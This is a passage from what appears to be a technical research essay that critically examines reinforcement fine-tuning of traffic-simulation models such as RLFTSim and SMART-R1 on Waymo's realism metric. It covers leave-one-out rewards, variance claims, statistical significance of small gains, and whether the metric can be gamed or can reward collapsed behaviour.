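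Optimising for closeness to the recording reduced the mean error by 8%, but the closest rollout was further from the recording than before. Li and colleagues' planner showed the same pattern when its paths became more alike.

### Rewarding the whole set

The last row of the table comes from a different kind of reward. *RLFTSim* uses Waymo's realism meta-metric to score a set of rollouts jointly rather than one by one. The metric measures how probable the recorded behaviour is under the whole set. A rollout's value therefore depends on the others in the set, and an unusual rollout can be valuable because it contributes something they lack.

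Training needs a reward for each rollout, however, while the metric gives one score per set. *RLFTSim* works out each rollout's contribution by leaving it out. If $M_{-i}$ is the score of the set without rollout $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_{-j} - M_{-i}$$

A rollout earns a positive reward if the set does worse than average without it. The rewards in each set add up to zero.

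Suppose a recorded car stands still for half the time and moves for the other half. In three of four rollouts the car never moves, and in the fourth it never stops. With "stopped" and "moving" as the only two speed bins, the score is the geometric mean of their shares:

| Set | Stopped | Moving | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rollouts | 75% | 25% | 0.433 |
| Without one of the stationary cars | 67% | 33% | 0.471 |
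| Without the moving car | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The average leave-one-out score is $(3 \times 0.471 + 0)/4 \approx 0.354$. Each stationary car therefore gets a reward of $0.354 - 0.471 \approx -0.118$, and the moving car gets $+0.354$. In a set with three moving cars and one stationary one, the rewards would be reversed. (The real metric puts a small amount into empty bins, so the score would be slightly above zero.)

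But the metric pools time steps, so two cars that never move and two that never stop would together score 0.5, the same as four copies of the recording.

### The variance argument

*RLFTSim* uses these rewards to update the model with REINFORCE, and proves that, on average, this gives the correct gradient of the expected score of a set of $N-1$ rollouts. The proof relies on the fact that $M_{-i}$ doesn't depend on rollout $i$, so it acts as an ordinary baseline when subtracted.

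It then compares the reward's variance with that of a simpler alternative, which scores each rollout on its own and subtracts the average score of the others. For rollouts of $T$ steps, and assuming among other things that time steps are independent, the variances are of order

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{leave-one-out}) = O\Bigl(\frac{1}{N^2 T}\Bigr), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{single rollouts}) = O\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\Bigr)$$

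Removing one of $N$ rollouts changes the pooled histogram by about $1/N$, so the rewards should shrink by a factor of $N$ and their variance by a factor of $N^2$. Measurements with the pretrained model show the same trend.

The lower variance is weaker support for the method than *RLFTSim* suggests, because the useful part of the reward shrinks by the same factor as the noise. Dividing the simpler reward by $N$ would also reduce its variance by a factor of $N^2$, without making it any more informative. The better argument is that the leave-one-out reward lets the rollouts match the recorded behaviour as a group, while the simpler reward scores them separately and so favours rollouts that each reproduce it alone.

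The leave-one-out reward did slightly better in the experiments. It raised realism on the validation scenes from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while the simpler reward raised it to 0.7821. The difference was again significant in the paired test.

Both gains are small partly because the models had little room to improve. On a fifth of the validation scenes, *RLFTSim* raised the score from 0.7769 to a peak of 0.7818 after half a pass through the training data. Copies of the recorded future scored 0.8293 on the same scenes, so fine-tuning closed about 9% of the gap. A model with only one epoch of pretraining improved more, from 0.7507 to 0.7642. The method also improved TrafficBots, which outputs continuous actions instead of tokens, from 0.7174 to 0.7231.

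A further stage teaches the model to drive towards goals that a user sets, which can partly make up for missing behaviour. On 100 scenes with goals that the recorded driver had not chosen, the starting model passed within two metres of the goal 43% of the time, and the goal-trained versions did so 51% to 75% of the time. A tester could therefore request a driver who turns instead of going straight, but would still have to decide how often that should happen.

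### SMART-R1

The other prominent system trained on this metric is SMART-R1. In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) say they aim to align traffic with human preferences and evaluation metrics, but the reward $r$ is Waymo's metric, and no person compares rollouts.

SMART-R1 has a simpler way of deciding which simulations to reinforce. It subtracts a fixed threshold, so that the advantage is

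$$A = r - 0.77$$

because the starting model scores about 0.77 on average. A simulation that scores 0.80 has an advantage of $+0.03$, which makes its moves more probable, and one that scores 0.72 has an advantage of $-0.05$. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ limits how far the model moves. (As printed, the estimate of the divergence has one ratio upside down and can be negative, presumably a typing error.)

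Any fixed threshold gives the right gradient on average, but this one doesn't account for how difficult each scene is. On an easy road where the model usually scores 0.85, even a below-average rollout gets a positive advantage. A leave-one-out baseline avoids this source of noise by comparing each rollout only with the others from the same scene.

Reinforcement learning sits between two rounds of closed-loop supervised fine-tuning, which pulls the model towards the recording. Pei and colleagues intend the final round to restore behaviour that the reward has pushed out. They tested the stages on 2% of the validation scenes:

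| Training after imitation | Realism | Error of closest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 | 1.434 m |
| Supervised | 0.7734 | 1.398 m |
| Supervised twice | 0.7730 | 1.419 m |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 0.7740 | 1.422 m |
| Supervised, reinforcement, supervised | 0.7746 | 1.419 m |

These differences are too small to establish the order. *RLFTSim*'s standard error of about 0.0003 on the full validation set corresponds to about 0.0023 on 2% of it. Comparing models on the same scenes removes some of that noise, but the whole range in the table is only 0.0021. Changing the threshold or the KL weight changed the score by at most 0.0016, so the same doubt applies to those tests. Pei and colleagues' finding that PPO lowered the score to 0.7611 is more convincing.

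The leaderboard result is based on far more scenes. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, compared with 0.7846 for the earlier supervised method it builds on. Road departures, one of the ten features, account for about 60% of that gain. Their score rose from 0.9524 to 0.9554 and has a weight of 25%, which adds 0.00075 of the 0.0012.

### Is the metric a safe target?

Training on Waymo's metric answers the original objection only if the metric is highest when the generator matches real traffic, and that depends on where the formula takes logarithms.

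On the narrow road, let $s$ be the share of rollouts in which the driver yields, and take a feature with one value when the driver yields and another when the driver goes first. Over many such scenes, the average log-likelihood of the recordings is

$$0.75 \ln s + 0.25 \ln(1-s)$$

which is highest at $s = 0.75$, the true share. The average likelihood is

$$0.75\,s + 0.25\,(1-s) = 0.25 + 0.5\,s$$

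which is highest at $s = 1$. A generator with the true shares gets 0.625, and one whose drivers always yield gets 0.75. A metric of this second kind would reward the very collapse that scoring the whole set is supposed to prevent.

Leaving out rollouts one at a time wouldn't help in that case. If the score is the share of rollouts that match the recording, a matching rollout always earns $1/(N-1)$ more than a non-matching one, however many others match, so the set's reward again works as a reward for single rollouts.

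The official formula mixes the two. Montali and colleagues average logarithms over the time steps of a rollout, then take ordinary averages over features and scenes. Accounts differ on how the metric combines the road users in a scene. Cornelisse describes an ordinary average, which would make "always yield" the best answer. *RLFTSim*'s formula takes a geometric mean over road users as well. If a scene has $n$ evaluated road users with equally long records, and only one of them faces this choice, the best share under that formula satisfies

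$$\frac{s}{1-s} = 3^{\,n/(n-1)}$$

That gives 90% for two road users and 77% for nine, the most the challenge evaluates. The metric is therefore nearly a proper target in busy scenes but favours the majority outcome in quiet ones. Training with only four rollouts probably has the opposite effect, because so small a set can miss an outcome entirely, which removes most of the feature's score under a geometric mean.

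In practice, neither system shows a collapse. After *RLFTSim*'s training, the mean error was slightly lower, but the closest rollout was about 1% further from the recording, which could reflect a small loss of variety. On the test scenes, SMART-R1's closest rollout was slightly nearer to the recording than its predecessor's. Pei and colleagues show a cautious and an assertive rollout of one junction, so the model can still produce both styles, although we can't tell from two chosen examples how often each occurs. *RLFTSim* adjusts its KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.01 nats, so the model may not have changed enough for the metric's flaws to matter.

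Stronger optimisation would expose those flaws. Cornelisse argues that, past some point, improving the score only reproduces labelling errors in the recordings. A generator can do this if the errors are predictable, for example if they mostly occur where cars park close together. SMART-R1 improved most on road departures, which are also the most common failure in the recordings, and its paper doesn't show whether the model learned to drive better or to copy errors. A generator could also exploit the metric's unsmoothed bins, where Cornelisse found that a tiny change in distance can make the likelihood jump.

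The metric may also have little left to detect. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, a faster version of the same evaluation, gives reference scores on 229 validation scenes without recorded collisions or departures. Copies of the recordings score 0.832, a fine-tuned SMART model 0.805 and random driving 0.485. The SMART model's score is therefore 92% of the way from that of random driving to that of the recordings.

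*RLFTSim* acknowledges that the metric is a proxy for realism and that its saturation may partly reflect flaws in the metric rather than near-perfect simulation. The slides for its conference talk list potential reward hacking as a subject for further study.

Researchers could check for diversity loss directly, without the metric or human judges, by counting how often recorded drivers went first in encounters like the one on the narrow road and comparing that share with the generator's. Waymo's training data has almost 487,000 scenes, and many must contain such encounters. A sample of a thousand would give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to easily distinguish the 25% of real drivers from the 11% in the generator tuned with $\beta = 1$.
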